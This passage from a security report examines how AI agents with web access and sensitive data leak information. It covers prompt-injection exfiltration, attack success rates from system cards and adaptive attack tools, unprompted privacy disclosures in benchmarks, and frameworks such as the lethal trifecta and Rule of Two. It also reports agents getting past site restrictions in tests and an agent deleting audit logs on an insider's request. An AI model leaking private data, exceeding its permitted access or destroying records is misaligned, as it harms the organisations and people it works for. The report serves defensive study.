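GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the two studies were small, so the studies' leak rates do not describe current products. Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on ChatGPT, using their own account and a fake secret. The secret leaked in none of 48 valid trials, although the same kinds of attack had succeeded up to 100% of the time when the researchers used GPT-4o directly.

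The researchers could not establish why they saw no leaks from ChatGPT. It may have used a different model, stricter instructions or a filter on web pages, for example. With only 48 trials, the result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%. They also looked for the secret only in ChatGPT's replies, so they would have missed a request sent in the background, which is how the data escaped in 95% of Lan and colleagues' successful attacks.

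For more recent models, the best figures come from system cards, which are developers' reports on their model tests. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose. In an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card gave some benchmark scores but no attack success rates for each type of agent, while Google's Gemini 3 card reported improvements over previous models but not the rates themselves.

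Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from the security company Gray Swan, which built its test with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several model developers. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions and used them in 37 scenarios involving coding, tools and control of a computer screen. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeded within a given number of attempts.

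| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not exact, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever protections those included. The Claude models did have general safety filters, which sometimes passed a request to an older Claude model.

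These rates cover more than data theft, because an attack also counted as successful if it made the agent destroy data, compromise a system or make an unwanted payment. For Fable 5.1, the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in the computer-control scenarios and 0.0% in the tool-use ones, which are closer to an office agent that queries databases.

### Tests with more determined attackers

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers adapt. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, which improves its attacks using earlier attempts. A separate browser test reused attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The results below are for Fable 5.1. The "safeguards" are Anthropic's checks for injected instructions, and the browser test added a filter on risky actions.

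| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer control, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The browser test is the most relevant to the research agent. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios. Some attacks succeeded without safeguards, but Anthropic judged them all to be of low severity. However, the attacker did not adapt to Fable 5.1, and 110 scenarios are too few to rule out a low success rate. The upper limit is about 3.4%, calculated by the same method that gives 7.4% for the ChatGPT trials.

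The coding results look much worse, but Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it used for the test. A real attacker would rarely know the target so well, and 200 attempts might attract attention. Even so, the results show that a determined attacker could succeed in 36 of 40 scenarios with the safeguards on.

Most of Fable 5.1's failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a safety filter detects a possible request for help with hacking. In the test with the stronger Shade and no safeguards, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had made the system easier to attack in a different way from the misuse it was meant to prevent, so an organisation needs to know which other models may answer besides the one it selected.

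Attack success rates also change when the test changes. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, and its headline suggested that the model might have solved prompt injection in browsers. It also reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. In the later Fable 5.1 card, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, the rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 4.8%. Without safeguards, attacks on the model succeeded in 7 of 110 browser scenarios.

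Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. It also reports a weakness, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes as a greater tendency to obey hostile text that users paste into the chat. An employee who pastes a supplier's email into the chat may therefore face more risk than one who lets the agent open it. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models can treat outside text as if it had a user's authority.

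Smaller models are improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported better resistance to such commands in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. An organisation that uses a cheap model for routine email and a more expensive one for research needs test results for both, because an attacker can choose which agent to write to.

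### Why a low rate per attempt can still matter

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Suppose an agent reads each one, and each attack has a 0.1% chance of success, the rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's test. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each attempt:

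| Emails | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Independence means that the result of one attempt tells us nothing about the next. This is unlikely to be true of identical emails read by agents that use the same model, since a wording that fails once will often fail again. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 make it possible to compare the formula with what happened:

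| Test | Predicted share of scenarios with a success | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer control | 13% | 14% |
| Browser, without safeguards | 23% | 9% |
| Coding, original Shade, with safeguards | 98% | 45% |

The formula worked well for computer control, where there were only two successes, but greatly overestimated the success rate in the other two tests. In those tests, the successes were concentrated in a few vulnerable scenarios, while every attempt failed in other scenarios. The 63% in the email example is therefore probably too high if all the emails are the same. An attacker who varies the wording would come closer to that figure.

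If each hostile email has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand of them produce one success on average, even if the attempts are not independent. But the successes may then be concentrated in a few emails, with most achieving nothing and one that works possibly working on many agents. A company whose employees all use the same agent could receive dozens of different hostile emails without losing anything, and then lose data from many inboxes to the next one.

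## Can an agent disclose information when nobody attacks it?

An agent can disclose private information while doing the work its user asked for. It may type a confidential contract term into a search engine, fill in an optional box on a web form, or mention a colleague's illness in a message to a client. In tests without an attacker, agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 2% to 98% of tasks, depending on the model, its instructions and the choice of tasks. Filters that detect malicious instructions do not prevent these disclosures, because no such instructions are involved.

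### Searches, forms and files

Suppose an employee asks the research agent whether the late-payment charge in a supplier's contract is normal. The agent might search for the supplier's name and "4% late payment charge", which discloses a confidential contract term to the search company. A search for typical late-payment charges in supply contracts would probably find equally useful pages.

An agent can make a similar mistake when it fills in a web form. A quotation form for office software may have fields for the number of staff, the current supplier and the budget. The seller needs only the number of staff, but an agent that has the budget in its files may enter it too and weaken the company's bargaining position. An agent can also disclose information by choosing the wrong service, for example by uploading a contract to a free online translator when the company pays for a confidential one.

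These mistakes are difficult to prevent by giving the agent only the data it needs. Designers of ordinary software can decide in advance which data each field requires. But *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent receives its task in everyday language, and nobody may know exactly what data it needs until the work has begun.

### A planned acquisition in five searches

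Northgate, an invented maker of hospital equipment, is secretly planning to buy a smaller company called Arden Scanners. An employee gives the research agent the draft agreement and asks whether the terms are reasonable. The agent runs five searches:

| Search | What an observer of the searches so far could infer |
|---|---|
| Arden Scanners revenue 2025 | Someone is interested in Arden, perhaps a customer or a student |
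| Arden Scanners largest shareholders | They want to know who owns it |
| merger approval rules medical scanners | They may be considering a takeover |
| usual break fee €400 million acquisition | The price may be about €400 million |
| Northgate credit rating | Northgate may be the buyer |

A break fee is a payment that one side owes if a deal collapses. No search names both companies, so a filter that checked each search for both names would allow them all. But someone who saw the whole series could guess the plan and buy Arden's shares before the announcement. Researchers call this the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that reveal little separately reveal much more together.

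### AgentDAM

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) tested whether web agents use only the personal data a task requires. They ran their own copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, where programmers work on code together. Each of the 246 tasks came with invented emails, chats or notes that mixed useful information with private details the task did not need. GPT-4o then checked the agent's actions for those details.

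In one task, the agent had to report a software fault using the user's notes. It copied into the report a passage about a project at the user's previous employer, including former colleagues' names.

The researchers repeated the test with instructions that described sensitive data and gave worked examples of how to leave it out.

| Model | Leaks without privacy instructions | Leaks with them | Tasks completed, without and with |
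|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1%, 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5%, 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0%, 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3%, 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2%, 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0%, 30.9% |

Every model leaked less with the instructions, but each also completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because it refused some harmless ones. Most of the improvement was in forum posts, where the number of tasks in which at least one model leaked information fell from 89 to 18 out of 96. For the shop's contact form, that number fell only from 22 to 16 out of 42.

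Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether sharing the private details would be acceptable. They conclude that such questions make models look more careful than they are. This was true of GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% on the questions but kept the details private in only 63.8% of tasks. Llama 3.3 scored higher in the tasks (88.2%) than on the questions (81.7%). The paper's comparison exaggerates the gap, because it appears to repeat the task-completion rates where the privacy scores should be.

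These models are now old, so the leak rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Optional boxes and revealing clicks

Forms remained a problem in a later test of agents that operate phone apps. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) reports that leaving unnecessary boxes empty was the hardest of three privacy tests for every model. The agents did worst in an imitation government-services app with many questions about identity, where they scored 41%. They entered information they already had into visible boxes that the task did not require, without the app having to trick them.

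An agent can also disclose information through what it clicks on. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) had agents shop for invented people on the real Amazon and eBay sites in 1,080 runs. One of these people had recently divorced and wanted glucose test strips. An agent could disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a product for divorced people. The shop could record either action.

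With GPT-4o and an agent program called Browser-Use, the researchers counted 905 direct disclosures through clicks and similar actions on Amazon, and 182 through typed text. They describe more disclosures through actions than text as the general pattern, but on eBay the same combination produced 28 through actions and 58 through text. Which route is more common therefore depends on the site, but a filter that reads only typed text would miss disclosures on both.

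In a trial with 13 of the invented shoppers, Roh and colleagues told the agent to be careful and not to use irrelevant information. Disclosures rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions. The researchers suggest the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. Thirteen shoppers are too few to establish that, but the result is a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

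Removing the private details before the agent started worked better. Task completion rose in seven of 12 comparisons, by up to 17.9 percentage points, and fell noticeably in only one. However, the researchers already knew which details each task needed, and they checked by hand that the sensitive ones were gone. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested something closer to everyday use, with GPT-4o removing unnecessary details automatically. GPT-4o agents still leaked in 14.2% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

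### Research agents with company files

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that combine private company documents with web searches. Its 1,001 tasks use documents from three fictional companies. Each task is a chain of questions in which the agent needs one answer to find the next.

In one example, the agent must find how much traffic a shop called Lee's Market gained in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in an internal document. The agent must then find the year in which Instagram's share of some content was 15%. It searches the web for the shop's growth and then for the 15% figure, so someone reading the searches in order can work out that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

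A second model, acting as the observer, saw only the web searches and tried to guess private facts about the company. The researchers counted a leak if any guess was at least partly correct. They also tried a prompt that warned the agent about this risk.

| Model | Leaks without the warning | Leaks with it | Whole tasks solved, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% | 52.4%, 58.3% |
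| StepFun 3.5 Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% | 51.4%, 51.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.0% | 25.5% | 48.7%, 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.4% | 27.2% | 48.4%, 50.1% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% | 15.2%, 25.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.7% | 1.9% | 63.6%, 60.8% |

The warning nearly eliminated leaks from Gemma 4 but made no difference to StepFun. It seems to have worked mainly by making agents search less often, without changing what they typed when they did search.

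Training an agent only to solve more tasks made it leak more. Qwen3 4B solved 59.3% of tasks after this training, up from 48.7%, but its leak rate rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It also ran about twice as many searches, which gave the observer more information.

Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty for searches that revealed information, based on both what each batch of searches revealed by itself and what it added to earlier batches. The leak rate fell to 6.5%, and the agent still solved 58.1% of tasks. When they penalised only what each batch revealed by itself, the leak rate was 15.1%. The trained agent named the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% before training.

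Most organisations can't retrain a commercial model, but they may be able to edit its searches. The researchers tested software that checked each search before it was sent and removed the company's name, along with any other names and figures it recognised from the private documents. This reduced the untrained Qwen3 4B's leak rate from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of tasks it solved.

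Northgate's secret is the question its agent is researching, so hiding names and figures might still not protect it. The observer guessed the research question in 51.1% of the untrained agent's tasks and in 24.2% after the privacy training. When Claude Opus 4.7 did both the guessing and the grading on 100 of the tasks, those rates were 96.3% and 75.7%. It may have guessed better or graded more generously, but either way, the privacy training left much of the agent's purpose visible.

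The study is a stress test. Its observer saw every search for one task in order, whereas a search company might see many employees' searches mixed together. The researchers also discarded questions that an agent could easily research without using the private answer. All the agents used open models, so the leak rates are not estimates for commercial research products.

### Messages to the wrong person

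An agent can disclose information without being attacked, by sending someone details that are appropriate only for other people. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents ordinary requests, such as sending a colleague a status update. The agents could see a person's messages, calendar and to-do list, and had to decide what to include. The table shows results for five of the agents on 117 tasks.

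| Model | Included everything needed | Disclosed something unsuitable | Refused or avoided the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4's low disclosure rate of 18.8% partly reflects its refusal of 41.9% of the tasks. Among the tasks it attempted, the rate was 32.4%. In a separate test where the agents operated the apps themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

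The average disclosure rate across all 15 agents was 67.9%, but Goel and Gurevych had searched for tasks in which other models disclosed too much. They advise using the results to compare models, not to predict how often disclosures happen at work.

Instructions helped much more here than in the SPILLage trial. The researchers tested three versions of the instructions on three models. One version told the agent to identify the recipient and decide what would be appropriate for that person before writing. Among attempted tasks, the average disclosure rate fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents included the necessary information more often. These instructions may have worked better because they gave the agent a specific check to make, while Roh and colleagues' warning only told it to be careful.

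Goel and Gurevych also had a separate model remove unsuitable details from finished messages. The disclosure rate fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it often removed necessary details too.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found privacy violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases in simulated office work. More useful agents often committed more violations, but in Gurung and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 solved the most tasks and leaked the least.

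### The laboratories' decisions on live internet access

These studies used invented people and companies, so they cannot establish how often organisations lose information this way. None of AgentDAM, SPILLage, MosaicLeaks or Goel and Gurevych's test measured file uploads to the wrong service. Real cases may also go unnoticed, like the data thefts described earlier.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its operators did not intend, by submitting a sensitive form when it should not have or by reaching data despite a restriction. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed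 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Most of these cases concern what Claude did or accessed, so they are only indirect evidence about leaks of private data.

OpenAI made a similar decision about training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* included containment during research among the company's safety measures.

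OpenAI says these research environments differ from the ones its customers use, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. Neither company's decision removes web access from agents that organisations already run.

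## Why do security teams flag the combination and not each part?

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private information, the attacker can influence the agent, and the information has a way out. Many useful agents meet one or two of these conditions, so a separate alert for each would mostly flag agents that work as intended. Security products therefore look for combinations. But some rules check only who may use an agent. The research agent passes those rules even though a hostile web page could make it send out the contents of a contract.

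### Findings, issues and attack paths

Tenable's user guide separates findings from issues. A finding is a single alert, such as "Agent has sensitive data in his knowledge base", and may need no action on its own. An issue is a problem that someone has to deal with, such as "Agent contains sensitive information and open to the web". The HR agent's personnel records would produce a finding, but the agent needs those records to do its work. If the agent's maker opened it to the public, the same records would become part of an issue.

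Flagging only the combination can shorten a security team's list. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, of which 400 have sensitive knowledge, 50 are internet-facing and 15 fall into both groups. Alerts for either property would cover 435 agents (400 + 50 − 15), while alerts for the combination would cover 15. Tenable's *Mastering agentic AI security through exposure management* claims that a typical organisation may have thousands of agents, but gives no source.

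Some issues involve only one property, such as Tenable's other example, "Agent contains a risky tool". This makes sense for a tool that can do serious damage by itself, like one that deletes records, but the guide's glossary doesn't define "risky".

In January 2026, Microsoft described two checks in its security product Defender. The first draws an attack path, a map of the steps an attacker could take from one system to another. In Microsoft's example, the path runs from an interface that anyone on the internet can contact, through an agent, to the storage that holds the agent's sensitive data. Defender also lists steps for closing the path.

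The second check flags agents with a high risk of indirect prompt injection, based on what their tools can do together and how much harm misuse of those tools could cause. If a high-risk agent also acts with little supervision, Defender recommends that a person approve its actions.

The attack path check would be more useful for the customer agent, which strangers can contact directly. The research agent has no public interface, so a team that looked only at paths from the internet could miss it. The injection check should find it, because the agent can both open web pages and read contracts. Microsoft illustrates both checks with screenshots but gives no figures for missed agents or false alarms.

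### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous together:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot instruct the agent, and without external communication the data stays inside. Willison collected dozens of attacks on well-known products and reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that let data out.

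Vendors cannot do this for customers who combine tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is an MCP tool for GitHub, where programmers store code. The tool could read public problem reports written by an attacker, open private code, and publish that code in a proposed change.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, which Meta says should apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent must have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

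- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. A new session starts with a fresh prompt. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session must have supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

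Meta credits the trifecta as an inspiration, but the two rules differ:

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Theft of private data | Theft or harmful actions |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Send data out | Send data out or change something |
| Scope | All the agent's tools together | One session |
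| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require supervision |

Suppose an agent reads incoming email and can delete customer records, but cannot send anything to anyone. It lacks the third part of the trifecta because no data can leave. But it has all three properties under the Rule of Two, because a hostile email could make it delete the records.

Willison is also less willing than Meta to rely on extra safeguards. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Meta accepts human approval as a safeguard, but warns that a user may confirm a request without thinking.

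### What "open to the web" adds

Each meaning of "open to the web" can supply two of the three parts:

| Setting | How an attacker's text gets in | How data gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing access | Strangers' messages | Replies to those strangers |
| Web access | Pages the agent reads | Requests the agent sends |

Sensitive knowledge supplies the third part of the trifecta, so a two-part description such as Tenable's can identify an agent with all three. But a product that checks only the access level would catch the case in the first row of the table and miss the one in the second.

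The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise notes that externally facing agents are more exposed to untrusted inputs. Counting these agents' replies as external communication reads the trifecta slightly more broadly than Willison does. He mainly describes a third party who attacks someone else's agent, whereas here the attacker is a stranger using the customer agent directly. The broader reading still fits because the customer records reach someone outside the organisation.

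Sometimes a setting supplies only one part of the combination. In ForcedLeak, the public form let strangers submit text but gave Noma no way to get data out.

### OWASP and government guidance

OWASP (2025) published its top ten security risks for agents on 9 December 2025. None of the ten titles mentions the combination of web access and sensitive knowledge. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of the first risk, "Agent Goal Hijack", in which hidden instructions redirect an agent. But EchoLeak also depended on Copilot's access to an employee's files and on a way to send their contents out.

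Other entries cover those parts. According to Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, the entry on tool misuse includes an internal query that leads to exfiltration. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* recommends reading the list as a set, because many of the risks appear when an agent can mistake untrusted content for instructions, chain tools and act with someone else's identity. A team that assessed each entry separately could find every risk tolerable and overlook what the risks allow in combination.

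OWASP also proposes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. For the trifecta, this means asking whether the agent needs all three capabilities before trying to protect them.

Government agencies give stricter advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, identifies web search as a route for indirect prompt injection. It advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

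Taken literally, this advice would remove private data from every agent, whatever its access level or tools, and rule out three of the four example agents. It also doesn't help organisations that have already connected agents to contracts or customer records decide which agents to fix first.

Two other Australian publications list the dangers differently. In guidance for security leaders, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) names excessive access, untrusted inputs and unguarded automated actions as separate ways AI can create new attack paths. In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warned about a "combination of autonomy, tool access and operational privileges". An agent could have all three without reading anything an outsider wrote.

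David C recommends a more precise rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Once the research agent opens a stranger's page, it should be able to do only what the stranger could do, so it should no longer be able to read contracts.

### The rules applied to the four agents

The table applies these rules to the four example agents. "Flag" means that the agent breaks the rule or needs attention under it.

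| Rule | FAQ bot | Customer agent | HR agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet-facing agents | Flag | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| No internet-facing agents with sensitive knowledge | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Lethal trifecta | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Rule of Two | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Non-sensitive tasks only | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Privileges drop to those of the text's author | Pass | Flag | Depends on its login | Flag |

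The first two rules use only the access level to decide whether an agent is open, so the research agent passes both. The second rule is better than the first because it clears the FAQ bot, but it still accounts only for attacks by an agent's users. A team could catch the research agent by changing the second rule to flag any agent that has sensitive knowledge and is either internet-facing or able to use the web.

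Small changes to the HR agent can change the result. In the table, it has private data but no outside content and no direct way to send data out. If it also reads CVs and its chat window loads outside images, it has all three parts of the trifecta, even without web access. If it reads CVs and can edit personnel records but the window blocks outside images, the trifecta is incomplete, but the Rule of Two still requires supervision.

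Unlike the trifecta, the last rule would also flag the HR agent for using the personnel manager's login, even if no outsider is involved and no data leaves.

### Harm without the full combination

An agent can do damage without all three parts. In an invented example in the joint government guidance, an organisation lets an agent install software updates and change files on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes records that investigators might need. No private data leaves the company, so the trifecta doesn't apply. The Rule of Two would flag the agent only if the organisation treats employees' messages as untrustworthy.

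Disclosures without an attacker, described earlier, are another exception because they require private data and a way to send it, but no hostile text.

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and says it should supplement ordinary security measures, not replace them. However, Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a version of Meta's diagram that labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". An agent with only two of the properties is safer from the worst effects of prompt injection, but someone still has to check what it can change and whose login it uses.

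### When nearly every agent has all three

A flag that applies to almost everything is of little use for setting priorities. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agent products and found the trifecta "nearly universal". Their company, Adversa AI, which sells agent security, puts the figure at 98% and describes these products as critically vulnerable by default.

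The 98% figure describes products as sold, not the agents that organisations build with them. A Copilot Studio customer could build both the FAQ bot and the research agent, and only the research agent would have the trifecta. The researchers also chose products that represented the market and scored them from public evidence. The three capabilities make theft possible, but a product's defences might still stop an attack.

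Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring each agent twice, once as the vendor supplies it and once as the customer has configured it. They suggest ranking the remaining agents by whether each one runs tools and whether it does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage. They report that running tools explains 76% of the variation in "blast radius", their score for potential damage. They assigned that score themselves, so the percentage reflects their model of the risk, not losses from real attacks.

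Some organisations will decide that a useful agent needs all three properties. Meta recommends supervising these agents, but admits that supervision is impractical for some work, such as a background process that would have to keep interrupting someone for approval. For an agent that sorts email overnight, the organisation may have to remove one of the properties or accept the risk.

### Sensitive data that a scanner misses

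A rule about sensitive knowledge works only if someone has identified the knowledge as sensitive. Tenable's detection rules cover data such as payment card numbers, bank account numbers, private keys and health data. Northgate's plan to buy Arden Scanners might contain none of these, so Tenable may not raise an issue for an internet-facing agent that holds it.

Customers can choose a stricter setting, which catches weaker signs but produces more false alarms. It may catch a card number in an unusual format, but not necessarily a business secret written in ordinary words. Some data is also sensitive only when combined with other data. Tenable notes that an application's client ID is harmless by itself but can give someone access when paired with the matching secret.

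Willison's category of "private data" avoids part of this problem because it is broader than "sensitive information". An organisation could count every unpublished document as private. This would produce more flags, including one for the acquisition plan. The organisation could then use the scanner to decide which agents to examine first, without assuming that an unflagged agent is harmless.

### Public agents that are public on purpose

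Some flagged agents need to be public, such as a shop's agent that answers customers and looks up their orders. Tenable lets security staff mark such an issue as a "benign positive", meaning expected behaviour that looks suspicious, rather than a "false positive", where the alert itself was wrong.

Even an agent that is meant to be public can be unsafe, as Tenable's travel-booking test agent was. Before marking the shop's agent as benign, someone should check that each customer can retrieve only their own orders.

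The way staff silence an alert also matters. Suppose the FAQ bot triggers a rule about email addresses because its pages list the company's support addresses. Tenable offers two remedies:

- An exclusion can hide a specific address or every address at the company's domain. The rule would still detect customers' addresses at other domains if someone uploaded them later.
- An ignore rule turns off the whole detection rule for one agent, for all agents from one application, or for every agent. It would also hide customers' addresses.

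For an agent that is meant to be public, the exclusion is therefore the safer choice.

### Acceptable agents that become dangerous together

Checking agents individually can miss a combination that forms when they exchange information. In a hypothetical example from Tenable, a Copilot Studio agent that summarises web pages is connected to an Amazon Bedrock agent that runs important cloud processes. A hostile page could influence the first agent and, through it, the second. Tenable calls this a "toxic combination", though the harm in its example is tampering rather than data theft.

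The same problem could affect an organisation that split the research agent in two. One new agent can use the web but has no private files, and the other can read contracts but has no web access. Each is acceptable under the trifecta, but the result of connecting them depends on which way information travels:

| Connection | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Web agent sends text to contract agent | Mislead the contract agent, which has no direct way to send data out |
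| Contract agent sends text to web agent | Steal whatever contract details the web agent receives |
| Text travels both ways | Ask for particular contract details and have the web agent send them out |

In the second case, the attacker doesn't need to influence the contract agent. If the contract agent routinely gives the web agent a clause to research, the web agent has private data, outside content and a way to send data out. An inventory that listed the web agent's knowledge as "none" would be accurate about its files but would omit the private data it receives and could leak.

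Microsoft warns about coordinator agents, which direct several other agents and may also deal with customers. An attacker who controls a coordinator may be able to influence every agent under it. Microsoft Defender therefore treats coordinators as a separate category and can show an attack path from an internet-exposed interface to a coordinator.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. They warn that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first. Separation therefore helps only if the connection between the agents does not restore the combined access that the organisation meant to divide. A reviewer should assess connected agents as one system and trace what outside text can enter and what private data can leave.

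Memory can also connect two sessions of a single agent. An agent might read a hostile page on Monday and save some of its text to memory. On Tuesday, it might add that text to a prompt containing a contract, without opening any outside page. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include "Memory & Context Poisoning" among the ten OWASP risks. To apply the Rule of Two to such an agent, an organisation would have to count memories drawn from outside text as untrustworthy input, even in a new session.

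## How can an agent use the web without being able to send its data out?

Two designs let an agent use the web without sending its data out. In the first, the agent reads stored copies of pages, so no request reaches an outside website. In the second, designers split the agent so that the part that contacts websites never receives anything confidential. Both designs limit what the agent can do, and a hostile page can still make its answers wrong. Organisations can also withhold the sensitive knowledge from the agent, exclude outside users or keep untrusted text away from it.

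### Withholding the data, the users or the text

An agent can't leak data it never receives. If someone removed the supplier's name and the price from a contract, the research agent could still check the notice period, and neither an attacker nor a careless search could reveal the missing details. But the agent couldn't judge whether the price was fair, and other details, such as a delivery address, might still identify the supplier.

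Passwords and keys are easier to withhold because the model doesn't need to read them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit had found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file. In the design, each agent sends its requests to a separate program, which adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key, but can still use the agent to request anything the program allows.

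Making an agent organisation-only or isolating it keeps strangers out but does not stop hostile web pages from reaching it. A shop's customer agent restricted in this way could also no longer serve customers.

An organisation can also limit what the agent reads. If the research agent used only a subscription legal database, an attacker's page about notice periods would never enter its prompt. The agent would lose access to the rest of the web, and the database's owner would still see its searches. The organisation would have to check the database for comments or other text from outsiders, which even a reputable source can contain.

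### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the ways data can leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers manage themselves. The company intended it for people such as executives and security teams, and said most users do not need it.

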